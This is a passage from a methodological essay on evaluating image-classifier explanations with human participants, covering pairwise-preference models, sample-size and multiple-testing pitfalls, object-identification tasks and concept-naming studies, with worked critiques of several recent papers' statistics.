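If one method has strength 3 and another has strength 1, participants should choose the first method in three out of four comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would predict the same choices. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Some pairs can appear more often than others, and some need not appear at all. If a method wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit.

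Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, derive the formula from several starting points, which helps to show what it assumes. Two of its assumptions are that choices are independent once the strengths are known, and that odds multiply. If people choose A over B by two to one, and B over C by three to one, the model implies that they choose A over C by six to one. A related derivation assumes that the odds between two methods don't depend on which other methods are available.

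Published counts allow a check of the multiplication rule. In *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), people chose between explanations that humans, the language model GPT-4 and a program called ECII gave for sets of images. They preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's by 2,762 to 1,213, and GPT-4's to ECII's by 2,514 to 1,461. Multiplying the two odds predicts that they would prefer the human explanation to ECII's in 80% of choices. They did in 83%, so the rule worked fairly well.

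A single list of strengths cannot reproduce preferences that run in a circle. People might choose A over B because it is crisper, B over C because it marks a better region, and C over A because it has less noise. Cattelan notes that such circles can be systematic when items differ in several respects. Researchers should therefore look at the results for each pair before trusting an overall ranking.

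### Grad-CAM++ without its strongest rival

The image survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues shows how much a selection rate can depend on the rivals. Participants chose the example-based method in 89.6% of its comparisons, so its five rivals won an average of 10.4% of their comparisons with it. If each of the five won exactly 10.4%, Grad-CAM++'s rate against the remaining four methods is

$$\frac{5 \times 50.8 - 10.4}{4} = 60.9\%$$

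The same calculation for all five gives:

| Method | Published selection rate | Rate without the example-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | 60.9% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 57.0% |
| Plain pixel map | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 46.0% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 39.5% |

The assumption of equal losses is probably wrong, since better methods should lose less often to the example-based method. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for this, to the six published rates gives Grad-CAM++ a win rate of about 14% against the example-based method and 60% against the other four. The rate against the other four could be as low as 50.5%, if Grad-CAM++ won all the comparisons that the example-based method lost, or as high as 63.5%, if it won none of them.

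Grad-CAM++ would therefore probably have gained about ten points if the researchers had left out one competing method, even though nobody's opinion of Grad-CAM++ would have changed. Adding a very poor method would likewise raise every other method's rate. A figure such as "chosen in 61% of comparisons" means little without a list of the other methods compared.

### What counts as one observation

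Suppose that ten people each answer 15 questions about maps A and B. Six of them always choose A and four always choose B, so A wins 90 of the 150 answers, or 60%. The standard formula for the margin of error of a proportion $p$ based on $n$ independent observations is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The survey covers the preferences of only ten people. With $n = 10$, the 95% interval runs from 30% to 90%, which is compatible with a large majority for either map. Using $n = 150$ narrows the interval to between 52% and 68%, which makes A seem to have a real lead.

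Whether the sample size is 150 answers or 10 people depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation. Most surveys fall between these extremes because a person's answers are related but not identical. If each person gives $m$ answers and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 15 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.8, so 150 answers carry about as much information as 39 from different people.

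Jeyakumar and colleagues published 95% intervals for every selection rate, such as 50.8% ± 4.5 for Grad-CAM++. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. They do not say whether they resampled answers or people. Solving the formula above for $n$ gives the value that matches each published interval. Adding these values over all methods in the four surveys, and halving the sum because each comparison involves two methods, gives about 4,970, which is also the number of validated answers they collected from 455 people. The intervals are therefore as wide as they would be if every answer had come from a different person.

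This would be harmless if each person's answers were almost unrelated to one another. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the interval for Grad-CAM++ would widen to about ± 6, because each person saw the method about five times. The example-based method's lead is far too large for the wider interval to matter. The order of Grad-CAM++ and LIME was already uncertain, because only three points separate them.

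Bootstrapping by participant is safer. The computer randomly draws participants rather than individual answers, keeps all the answers of each participant it draws, and recalculates the selection rate. The answers of someone who always chooses A are therefore included or left out together. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval.

People may also contribute unequal numbers of answers. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asked people trained in art history to rank seven saliency maps of artworks, and included only those who completed at least 4 of the 14 tasks, so one participant could supply more than three times as many rankings as another. Averaging each person's rankings first would give everyone the same weight.

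### Eighty rankings or twenty people

Rashid and colleagues describe the 80 rankings from their 20 students as "80 independent judgments for every method". If the students had no preferences, the mean ranks of ShapBPT (1.79), Grad-CAM (2.41), LIME (2.56) and rectangular SHAP (3.24) would all be close to the middle value, $(k+1)/2 = 2.5$. The Friedman test measures how far they are from it:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_i - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

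The four squared deviations add up to 1.063. With $k = 4$ methods, the statistic is 51.0 for $N = 80$ rankings or 12.8 for $N = 20$ people. Rashid and colleagues report 19.56, which matches neither, and rounding in the published mean ranks is far too small to explain the difference. All three values exceed 7.81, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the students did prefer some methods to others.

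The Friedman test doesn't show which methods differ. For that, Rashid and colleagues used the Nemenyi test. It treats two methods as different if their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Demšar gives $q = 2.569$ for four methods at the 5% level. The critical difference is then 0.52 for 80 rankings and 1.05 for 20 people.

| Pair | Gap in mean rank | Different with $N=80$? | Different with $N=20$? |
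|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT and rectangular SHAP | 1.45 | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM and rectangular SHAP | 0.83 | yes | no |
| ShapBPT and LIME | 0.77 | yes | no |
| LIME and rectangular SHAP | 0.68 | yes | no |
| ShapBPT and Grad-CAM | 0.62 | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.15 | no | no |

Five of the six pairs differ if each of the 80 rankings counts separately, but only one does if each of the 20 students counts once. A sample size of 80 would be right if a student's four rankings were unrelated, and 20 would be right if each student gave the same order for all four photographs. The right sample size is presumably between the two.

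The reported p-values are also inconsistent with the sizes of the gaps between methods. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The Nemenyi test divides every gap by the same quantity, so a larger gap must give a smaller p-value. ShapBPT's lead over LIME is larger than its lead over Grad-CAM, but the reported p-value is higher for LIME (0.092) than for Grad-CAM (0.079). Recalculating the p-values would require the individual rankings.

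### Testing many pairs

Four methods form six pairs. If all the methods were equally good and each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. With six methods and 15 pairs, it would be 54%. The Nemenyi test already corrects for this. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

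Demšar advises against testing every pair when the only question is whether a new method beats the existing ones. Comparing ShapBPT only with its three rivals would take three tests instead of six. Applying Holm's procedure to the mean ranks gives the same results for ShapBPT as before. ShapBPT beats all three rivals with $N = 80$ but only the rectangular version with $N = 20$. In this survey, the unit of analysis matters more than the type of correction. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for testing every pair.

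The Nemenyi test has the same weakness as selection rates, because its result for two methods depends on which other methods were included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows this with invented results for five classifiers on 20 data sets, and the same numbers work for 20 people ranking five maps. Ten people give the order B, E, D, C, A, and the other ten give E, D, A, B, C. A and B tie in a direct comparison, since each is preferred by ten people. But A's mean rank is 4.0 and B's is 2.5, and the difference is significant under the test. This happens because the people who prefer B rank three other maps between it and A, while the people who prefer A rank it directly ahead of B.

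A research team can create this effect by accident if it enters several weaker variants of its own method. The variants rank just behind the main version and push a rival further down whenever the rival loses. Extra methods can also hide a real difference. In another example from Benavoli and colleagues, a direct test detects the difference between two methods 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time once three very different methods are added. They recommend testing each pair using only people's rankings of those two methods, and correcting for the number of pairs. The 80 rankings of ShapBPT and its rivals would allow this.

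### Photographs as a second source of variation

A study samples both the people who might use an explanation and the pictures a classifier might see. Having twice as many students rank maps of the same ladybug photograph doesn't show how they would rank maps of a bus.

Mixed-effects models deal with both kinds of variation at once. They combine fixed effects, which are the differences researchers want to measure, with random effects, which describe how much people or pictures vary around the average. For paired choices, the Bradley-Terry model can be extended in this way:

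$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = (\lambda_i + u_{si} + v_{mi}) - (\lambda_j + u_{sj} + v_{mj})$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the logarithm of method $i$'s strength, $u_{si}$ is person $s$'s liking for the method, and $v_{mi}$ is the advantage the method gets from photograph $m$. If one student loves crisp outlines, $u_{si}$ accounts for that preference so that it doesn't count as several separate votes. Cattelan describes models with the personal term, and the term for photographs works the same way.

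Ratings allow a simpler personal term, a baseline for how generously each person rates. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people each rated about 17 short descriptions of patients, and the model included a baseline for each person. These baselines also show how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people. The model leaves out differences in how people respond to the competing versions, a choice the paper calls "more conservative". That description is doubtful, because if people disagree about which version is better, ignoring this usually makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

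A baseline for each student doesn't help in modeling rankings or forced choices, because no student can score every method highly. If students rank four methods from 1 to 4, for example, every student's ranks average 2.5. A model of preference data therefore has to include each student's preferences for particular methods.

*SketchXplain* (2026), which tested sketches as explanations of image classifiers, used a random effect for participants. A model with only that random effect supports conclusions about new people looking at the same images, but not about new images. Studies in neighbouring fields often include random effects for both participants and images. *NeuroVolve* (2025), which compared six people's brain responses to 325 images, let baseline and response to image type vary by person, and gave each image its own effect. A difference then counts as significant only if it holds across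 people and images.

Whether differences between participants or between images matter more can depend on the study. *Category differences in similarity between fixation density maps and psychological potential fields* (2026) compared computed maps with where 18 people looked on sketches. For one measure, it found almost no variation between people, so more participants would have added little to that measure. But if a survey uses only four photographs, no statistical model can estimate well how much photographs vary.

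### Agreement between raters

A significant result shows that people's answers are not random. It doesn't show that people agree. For rankings, the usual measure of agreement is Kendall's $W$, which is 0 if the mean ranks are all equal and 1 if everyone gives the same order. It follows directly from the Friedman statistic:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)}$$

The mean ranks in the ShapBPT survey give $W = 0.21$, whether $N$ is 80 or 20. With 80 rankings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.20 between pairs of rankings, so the rankings agreed only weakly. The Friedman statistic of 51.0 would still be very strong evidence of a preference, because a large number of rankings can make a weak tendency highly significant.

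Part of the disagreement may come from the photographs, because $W$ also falls when a student gives one order for the butterfly and another for the bench. Calculating $W$ separately for each photograph would show how much the students disagreed about the same maps.

For two people who rate maps on an ordered scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

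$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, o_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, e_{ab}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ab}$ is the share of maps that the first person rated $a$ and the second rated $b$, and $e_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each rating. The weight $w_{ab}$ is often $(a-b)^2$. Suppose two people use a three-point scale, give each rating equally often, and agree on 60% of the maps. Then $\kappa_w$ is 0.70 if they are one point apart on the rest, and −0.20, worse than chance, if they are two points apart. Ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is 0.40 in both cases.

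### Averages that hide two groups

In a hypothetical study, 100 people choose between a saliency map and a row of training images. Of the 55 with no technical background, 90% choose the training images. The other 45 are engineers, and 90% of them choose the map. The training images receive 54% of all choices. A report of a "slight preference" for training images would describe neither group, and a developer who followed it by showing everyone training images would give most of the engineers the explanation they didn't choose.

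Mean ranks can hide a split between participants. If ten people order four maps A, B, C, D and another ten order them D, C, B, A, every map has a mean rank of 2.5. The Friedman statistic and Kendall's $W$ are both zero, and random clicking would give a similar result. Repeating a few questions later in the survey would help distinguish a split from random clicking, because people with firm but opposite tastes would repeat their own earlier answers.

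Preferences can differ widely even within a fairly uniform group. Cattelan analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities for a semester abroad. A good knowledge of Italian raised a student's preference for Milan by about as much as the gap between London, the most popular university overall, and Stockholm, the least popular.

If researchers have recorded a trait that might matter, they can add it to the Bradley-Terry model, as Cattelan does with languages. She also describes a technique that checks all the recorded traits, splits participants wherever their preferences clearly differ, and fits a separate model to each subgroup. Latent class models group participants by their answers, so they can reveal a split that nobody thought to ask about. They do not by themselves identify what kinds of people are in each group, so researchers still need to record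 participants' backgrounds.

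## Identifying the object from the highlighted region

A preference question has no right answer, so it can't distinguish participants who understood a map from those who liked its colours. The Grad-CAM paper of 2016 already included a question with a right answer, asking online workers which of two objects in a photograph a visualisation depicted. Both objects were in the photograph, so recognising them was not enough to answer. If a method highlighted both equally, workers would have to guess and would be right half the time.

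Later studies mostly use photographs of a single object and make the task harder by hiding everything the explanation did not mark.

### How the task works

Suppose a classifier labels an image "zebra" and a saliency map gives every pixel an importance value. Researchers keep the most important pixels, say the top 5%, and black out the rest. A participant sees a patch of striped flank and the question "What is this object?", with the options zebra, tiger, horse, okapi and "not sure". Researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it took, and some also ask how confident the participant feels. Time and confidence help distinguish someone who recognises the zebra at once from someone who hesitates and then guesses correctly.

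With four named options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The "not sure" option gives people an alternative to guessing, but researchers then have to decide how to score it. If 100 answers include 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 "not sure", accuracy is 60% when "not sure" counts as wrong, 80% when researchers exclude those answers, and about 66% when each one earns a quarter of a point, the average score for a guess. Excluding them makes a method that often leaves people unsure look much better, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

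### Revealing a photograph in fifteen steps

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, asked participants to name the object in a photograph as it was gradually uncovered. Each round began with an almost black image and revealed pixels in 15 steps, one every four seconds, starting with the most relevant. Participants typed a category as soon as they thought they recognised the object, and after a wrong answer they could try again until the minute was up. The 102 photographs came from 17 categories, such as bald eagle, school bus and airliner, so the chance of guessing correctly at random was 6% with one guess and 12% with two. The 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds.

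Four kinds of map determined the order of the pixels. Occlusion slides a black patch across the photograph and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops at each position. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the category's score back through the network to the pixels, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. For ProtoPNet, the researchers used only the location of the best-matching prototype and left out the training patch it resembled. The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players uncover the parts of a picture that would help a neural network recognise the object.

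| Source of the map | Rounds with a correct answer | Average pixels uncovered | Average answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 1.55 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 1.49 |
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 | 1.63 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 1.49 |

ProtoPNet ranks first by number of successful identifications, but it uncovered 55% more pixels than the human maps. It could uncover up to a sixth of the image, while LRP and Occlusion had to stop at 10%, or at the number of pixels in the ClickMe map if that was higher. ProtoPNet ranks last by pixel count, needing the fewest pixels on average for only 14 of the 102 photographs, compared with 16 for LRP, 29 for Occlusion and 43 for ClickMe.

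Pixel counts can also mislead, because they cover only the rounds that ended in a correct answer. For LRP and Occlusion, 90% of these rounds needed no more than about 6,500 pixels, compared with about 9,000 for ProtoPNet. This makes Occlusion look better than it was, since participants never found the answer in a quarter of its rounds.

The human maps were also at a disadvantage. ClickMe recorded how often players uncovered each pixel but not in what order, so Dawoud and colleagues began with the pixels uncovered most often. A person choosing what to reveal next would probably do better.

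The researchers conclude that the methods can match human explanations for recognising natural images, even though the maps marked quite different places. LRP's order of pixels correlated weakly with ClickMe's, while the orders from Occlusion and ProtoPNet often had no correlation with ClickMe's or a slightly negative one. People can apparently recognise a school bus from any of several parts, so a participant's correct answer can't show which of those parts the classifier used.

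### Five per cent of a lighthouse

Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, kept the visible area constant at exactly 5% of each photograph. They used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. Two of the four kinds of segment came from an earlier group of 25 people. Gaze segments show where those people looked while classifying the photographs, and drawn segments show the area they outlined as most relevant. The other two kinds came from Grad-CAM and from XRAI, which divides the photograph into regions of similar appearance and ranks them by the importance of their pixels.

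Participants at a university laboratory in Dresden saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then a segment. They pressed one key if the two matched and another if they did not; there was no "not sure" key. Half of the pairs matched, so chance accuracy was 50%.

In the first experiment, with 24 people, the wrong word could be any of the other five categories. That made mismatches too easy. A participant who had no idea that a dark square was a computer screen could still tell that it did not come from a desert. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, the wrong word always named the most similar category, so that lighthouses competed with windmills and offices with dining rooms. These are the error rates from the second experiment:

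| Source of the segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did worst on lighthouses and windmills but as well as the human segments on offices and dining rooms. XRAI did the opposite, and people also took longest over its indoor segments, about 1.3 seconds compared with 1.0 for the rest. Müller and colleagues looked at the segments to find out why and saw that Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse but not the top. In dining rooms it tended to highlight the dishes on the table, while XRAI highlighted chair seats, table legs and windows, which are also found in offices. A study using only photographs of single objects would have ranked the two methods in the opposite order from a study using only rooms.

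Afterwards, 32 of the participants rated how well each segment depicted its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings were consistent with the errors, with XRAI scoring higher than Grad-CAM for objects (8.6 versus 6.7) and lower for indoor scenes (4.5 versus 7.2).

The researchers then gave the same segments to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining. They counted a success if the true category was among the network's five highest-ranked categories out of 365. For objects, the network succeeded on 80% of the drawn segments, 50% of the XRAI segments, 35% of the gaze segments and 30% of the Grad-CAM segments. For indoor scenes, it failed on every segment of every kind, although people had made errors on only 6% to 16% of them.

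The comparison is uneven because people had to accept or reject one word, while the network chose among 365 categories and had not been trained on photographs that were 95% black. Even so, a region can clearly be enough for a person but not for the classifier. The task measures whether the marked region is enough for a human viewer, who has a lifetime of experience with objects such as dining tables. The network also did better on the objects when it was given what people had drawn than when it was given the regions meant to explain its own decisions.

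### Good for naming, bad for votes

In Müller and colleagues' experiments, people classified segments and then rated the same ones. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) also asked both kinds of question, but they changed the picture between the two, and the two sets of answers conflict.

Their method, MorphoSHAP, divides a photograph into connected bright and dark shapes, some nested inside others. It labels each shape by size and geometry, for example as a small circle or a large elongated structure, and estimates each shape's contribution with the same game-theoretic formula as SHAP. The survey compared MorphoSHAP with Grad-CAM, ShapBPT and the rectangular version of SHAP on 150 photographs from 150 ImageNet categories. Because many ImageNet names are obscure, the researchers added a plain word to each, as in "Schipperke (Dog)".

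Each of the 43 participants was to see 20 photographs, five per method. For each photograph, they saw one method's heatmap next to a masked copy and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four categories or "Not sure". For MorphoSHAP, the masked copy showed only the shape that the method rated most important. For the other three methods, it showed the top-ranked pixels, covering the same area as that shape. Participants then saw the whole photograph, the correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two heatmaps that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation".

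| Method | Correct names | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Rectangular version of SHAP | 81.6% | not given |

Participants named the object correctly most often with Grad-CAM, but it has the lowest published preference. ShapBPT beats it on preference, as it did in the survey by Rashid and colleagues, but trails it on naming by six points. The most likely reason is that participants saw different versions of Grad-CAM's map in the two tasks. The researchers cut the map down to the same area as the others for naming, but showed it at full spread for the vote, with instructions to avoid maps so broad that they became uninformative. Anyone following that instruction would mark down a large, diffuse region, even if its centre was the best clue to the object.

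Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret the naming results as showing that MorphoSHAP is significantly better, but their test shows only that the four methods are not all equal. With about 244 answers per method, the margin of error on the two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP is about five points. The researchers also say MorphoSHAP imposed the lowest mental load because it had the shortest median time, 6.78 seconds, although they found no significant difference in time between the methods.

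The paper doesn't explain how "Not sure" answers were scored. The published accuracies reproduce its test statistic (F = 4.4) if all 976 answers are counted as independent observations, so either "Not sure" counted as wrong or hardly anyone chose it. But the answers aren't independent, because each person gave about 20. Also, 43 people with 20 photographs each would give 860 answers, not 976. The preference shares add up to 99.9% with no share for the rectangular version of SHAP, although participants saw it and could pick two maps.

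### A map for an object that isn't there

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, again used photographs with at least two objects. They studied vision-language models, networks that link pictures with text and can, for example, score how well a photograph matches the word "dog". A saliency map for such a model should show which regions match the word, but a map for "cat" may highlight a dog when there is no cat in the picture.

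The researchers trace this to the way the models represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in partly the same direction. If a map depends linearly on the word's vector, the map for word $B$ contains a faded copy of the map for word $A$:

$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $V_{B\perp A}$ is the map for the part of $B$ not shared with $A$. For the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the cosine averages 0.59 in one such model. The remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the shared part of the vector before making the map.

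To test it, the researchers made maps with five methods, with and without the projection, for three words per photograph: two that named objects in the picture and one that named an absent object. The 200 participants, who did not know the word, each saw 30 maps, plus one easy map as an attention check. For each map they answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" The options were the two objects and "None of them", so chance was one in three. "None of them" was presumably the right answer when the word named something absent, so it did not mean "not sure". Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After seeing the correct answer, they rated how well the map helped them understand it, and the researchers report this second rating as trust.

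The projection raised accuracy, confidence and trust, and all three effects were highly significant. The analysis seems to average each person's answers within each of the ten combinations of method and projection, which is better than analyzing single answers. Ten averages from each of the 196 people who passed the attention check would give its 1,950 degrees of freedom. However, it still appears to treat one person's ten averages as independent.

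The choice of concepts given to the projection makes the user study's result harder to generalise. The projection removes the parts that a concept shares with others on a supplied list. For the user study, Bilgiç and colleagues limited that list to the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, so the method received in advance the same alternatives that participants had to tell apart. A user who doesn't know what the model might confuse with a dog would need a longer, more general list. The researchers tested such lists only with automatic measures, where they also helped.

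This version of the task tests whether the highlighted region depends on the word, which a masked photograph of a single object cannot test. If a map highlights the most conspicuous animal regardless of the word, participants will name that animal every time and be wrong whenever the word refers to something else.

### When the score misleads

If a program ignored the classifier and traced the outline of the main object, people shown only the area inside the outline would almost always name the object correctly. A high naming score can therefore come from a map that contains no information about the classifier.

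Limiting the area makes this harder, but the limit has to be tight. Müller and colleagues allowed 5%. In the MorphoSHAP survey, the limit was the size of MorphoSHAP's top shape, and shapes in the largest size class cover more than half of the photograph. If many of the top shapes were large, most masked photographs would have shown a recognisable object whichever method chose the pixels. That might explain why all four methods scored above 80%.

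Two regions of equal area can also differ in how easily people can identify the object from them. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels. The region's outline can also be a clue. Dawoud and colleagues note that players of the game that preceded ClickMe could recognise an object from the shape of the uncovered area. Methods that follow contours, such as MorphoSHAP and ShapBPT, may benefit from this effect. In the MorphoSHAP survey, participants also saw the full heatmap beside the masked photograph, and the area limit did not apply to the heatmap.

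The husky on the snow shows the opposite error. A map that accurately highlighted the snow would fail this task, while one that falsely highlighted the husky's muzzle would pass. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, that showing only the top 10% to 15% of an image may hide signs that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. But in photographs of whole scenes, background may help people as much as it helps the classifier. Müller and colleagues report that in an earlier study, people needed fewer segments to recognise a scene when an explanation method chose them than when other people did. The people who chose segments had picked the main object first and left out its surroundings.

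The classifier labelled the husky "wolf", so the map explains "wolf", but a survey that scores answers against the true category would count "husky" as correct. Prabhakaran and colleagues call their task "forward simulation", Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for predicting the model's output, but asked what the object was. They don't report results separately for photographs that the classifier got wrong. When the classifier is right, the true category and the model's output are the same, so the survey can't distinguish between them.

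### Controls

Showing regions of equal area is the simplest control, but testing a single size may not be enough. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the indoor segments shown to the network, XRAI overtook all the other sources at about 25% of the image, although at 5% its segments had been the hardest for people to identify. Testing people at several sizes would show whether a ranking depends on segment size. Researchers could also show a separate group only the region's shape, in white on black, to check whether people can name the object from its outline alone.

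With misclassified photographs, researchers can test whether a highlighted region conveys the true category or the classifier's answer. They should include both among the options and score the replies against each. If the classifier labeled a husky "wolf" but the region leads most people to answer "husky", the region shows the animal well but doesn't explain the error. If most people answer "wolf", they have probably seen something that also contributed to the classifier's error.

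The human maps used by Dawoud and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues were made without the classifier, but they mark what people find informative, so they don't show how well people can identify an object from an arbitrary region. None of the four newer studies included an automatic map made without the classifier, such as a random region or one chosen by an edge detector. Both are easy to make. Suppose people name 85% of objects from a method's regions and 60% from random regions of the same size and shape. The method's choice of location then adds 25 percentage points, and the remaining 60 come from how easy the photographs and answer options are. If people also name 85% from the edge detector's regions, they could have done just as well without any information from the classifier.

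## Recognising and naming the concept an explanation shows

A concept-based explanation is supposed to show something narrower than a whole object, such as stripes, a beak or a light background. Many methods find their concepts as unnamed patterns in a network's internal responses. ACE, for example, returns a group of similar image patches, and the viewer has to work out that they stand for "stripes". Researchers therefore test whether people can see what such patches have in common, and whether they agree on what to call it.

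### Four kinds of question

Suppose a method has found a concept in a zebra classifier and shows it as a row of patches from striped flanks. Researchers could ask about it in four ways:

| Task | Example item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder | Four striped patches and a patch of grass. Which one doesn't belong? | Share of correct answers |
| Match a region to a concept | A zebra with its flank highlighted, and five rows of patches showing stripes, manes, hooves, ears and grass. Which row matches the highlighted region? | Share of correct answers |
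| Judge consistency | The row of striped patches. Do these images share a concept, on a scale from 1 to 5? | Average rating |
| Name the concept | The row of striped patches. What is the concept, in one or two words? | Similarity between different people's names |

Researchers often borrow these tasks from earlier papers. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) took its matching and naming tasks from a 2021 paper on ICE, a method that finds concepts by breaking a network's feature maps down into a few recurring components. The methods it tested include ACE, from 2019. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) took its consistency ratings from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024).

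The intruder and matching tasks have right answers, but participants can find them without knowing what the concept is. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) includes an example item in which the intruder is the only bird among five images and also the only animal with a black coat. One participant may think the concept is "mammals" and another "pale fur", yet both will answer correctly.

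The wrong options also affect the score. A patch of grass is easier to spot among striped patches than a patch of mane would be. Müller and colleagues had the same problem with their masked photographs. Scores on different studies' intruder tasks are therefore not comparable.

### Three methods and 58 people

ConEx, the method that Elisha and colleagues proposed, first has the language model GPT-4o list visual attributes for each category, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation program then searches photographs for these attributes, and ConEx drops those that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object. For each remaining attribute, ConEx averages the network's responses to regions that show the attribute and subtracts the average response to other regions. The result is a direction in the network's internal space, which ConEx uses to find the attribute in new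 images.

With ACE, by contrast, the viewer names the concepts. MCD, the third method in the study, also finds its concepts automatically. ConEx probably had an advantage in a naming test because a language model had already put each of its concepts into words.

The study used five randomly chosen ImageNet categories. For each method and category, the researchers kept the ten concepts with the most influence on the classifier and represented each by its ten most typical samples. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidate concepts. All the candidates came from the same category, so recognising the object was not enough. Participants also said whether they could recognise each candidate concept and, if so, named it in one or two words. Each of the 58 participants completed 15 trials, one for every combination of method and category.

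The researchers calculated four measures. Selection accuracy is the share of correct matches, and the percentage of recognisable concepts is the share that participants said they could recognise. The other two compare the names. A program called GloVe turns each word into a vector, so that words with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If $v_{ik}$ is the vector for person $i$'s name for concept $k$, and $n_k$ people named that concept, then the similarity of names for the same concept is

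$$\text{same-concept similarity}_k = \frac{2}{n_k(n_k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_{ik}, v_{jk})$$

This is the average cosine over all pairs of people, and it should be high. The fourth measure is the average cosine between names for different concepts in the same category. It should be low, because two concepts with the same name are hard to tell apart.

| Method | Selection accuracy | Recognisable concepts | Same-concept similarity | Cross-concept similarity |
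|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. It is less clear how well ACE and MCD did in absolute terms, because participants could pick up to three of the five candidates, or none, and the paper doesn't say how it scored multiple picks. If a trial counted as correct whenever the right candidate was among those picked, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%, slightly more than ACE. If a correct trial instead earned one point divided by the number of candidates picked, random guessing would score 20% whether participants picked one, two or three.

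### Recognisable but hard to tell apart

ACE beat MCD on matching by 24 points (p = 0.028). Participants said they recognised more of MCD's concepts, but the 13-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), so the two methods' concepts may be equally recognisable.

This may be because people gave MCD's different concepts similar names. Its cross-concept similarity was the highest, significantly above ACE's. If five candidates for a dog category all show slightly different patches of fur, a participant could recognise every one as fur and still be unable to say which matches the highlighted region. Conversely, a participant might match two patches by their mottled brown colour without being able to say what they show.

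The difference between same-concept and cross-concept similarity is more useful than a low cross-concept similarity alone, because both similarities would be low if people named concepts at random. The difference is 0.07 for ACE, 0.08 for MCD and 0.24 for ConEx. With ACE and MCD, two people's names for the same concept were therefore only slightly more alike than their names for different concepts. ConEx's advantage is much clearer on this difference than on either similarity alone.

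### Names from people who recognised something

Participants named only the concepts they said they could recognise, which makes the same-concept similarity hard to compare between methods. A method can score higher because some of its concepts are so obscure that nobody tries to name them. Suppose half of a method's concepts are clear and have an average similarity of 0.6, while the other half are obscure and would average 0.2 if everyone had to guess. The method scores 0.4 if participants name all the concepts, but 0.6 if they skip the obscure ones.

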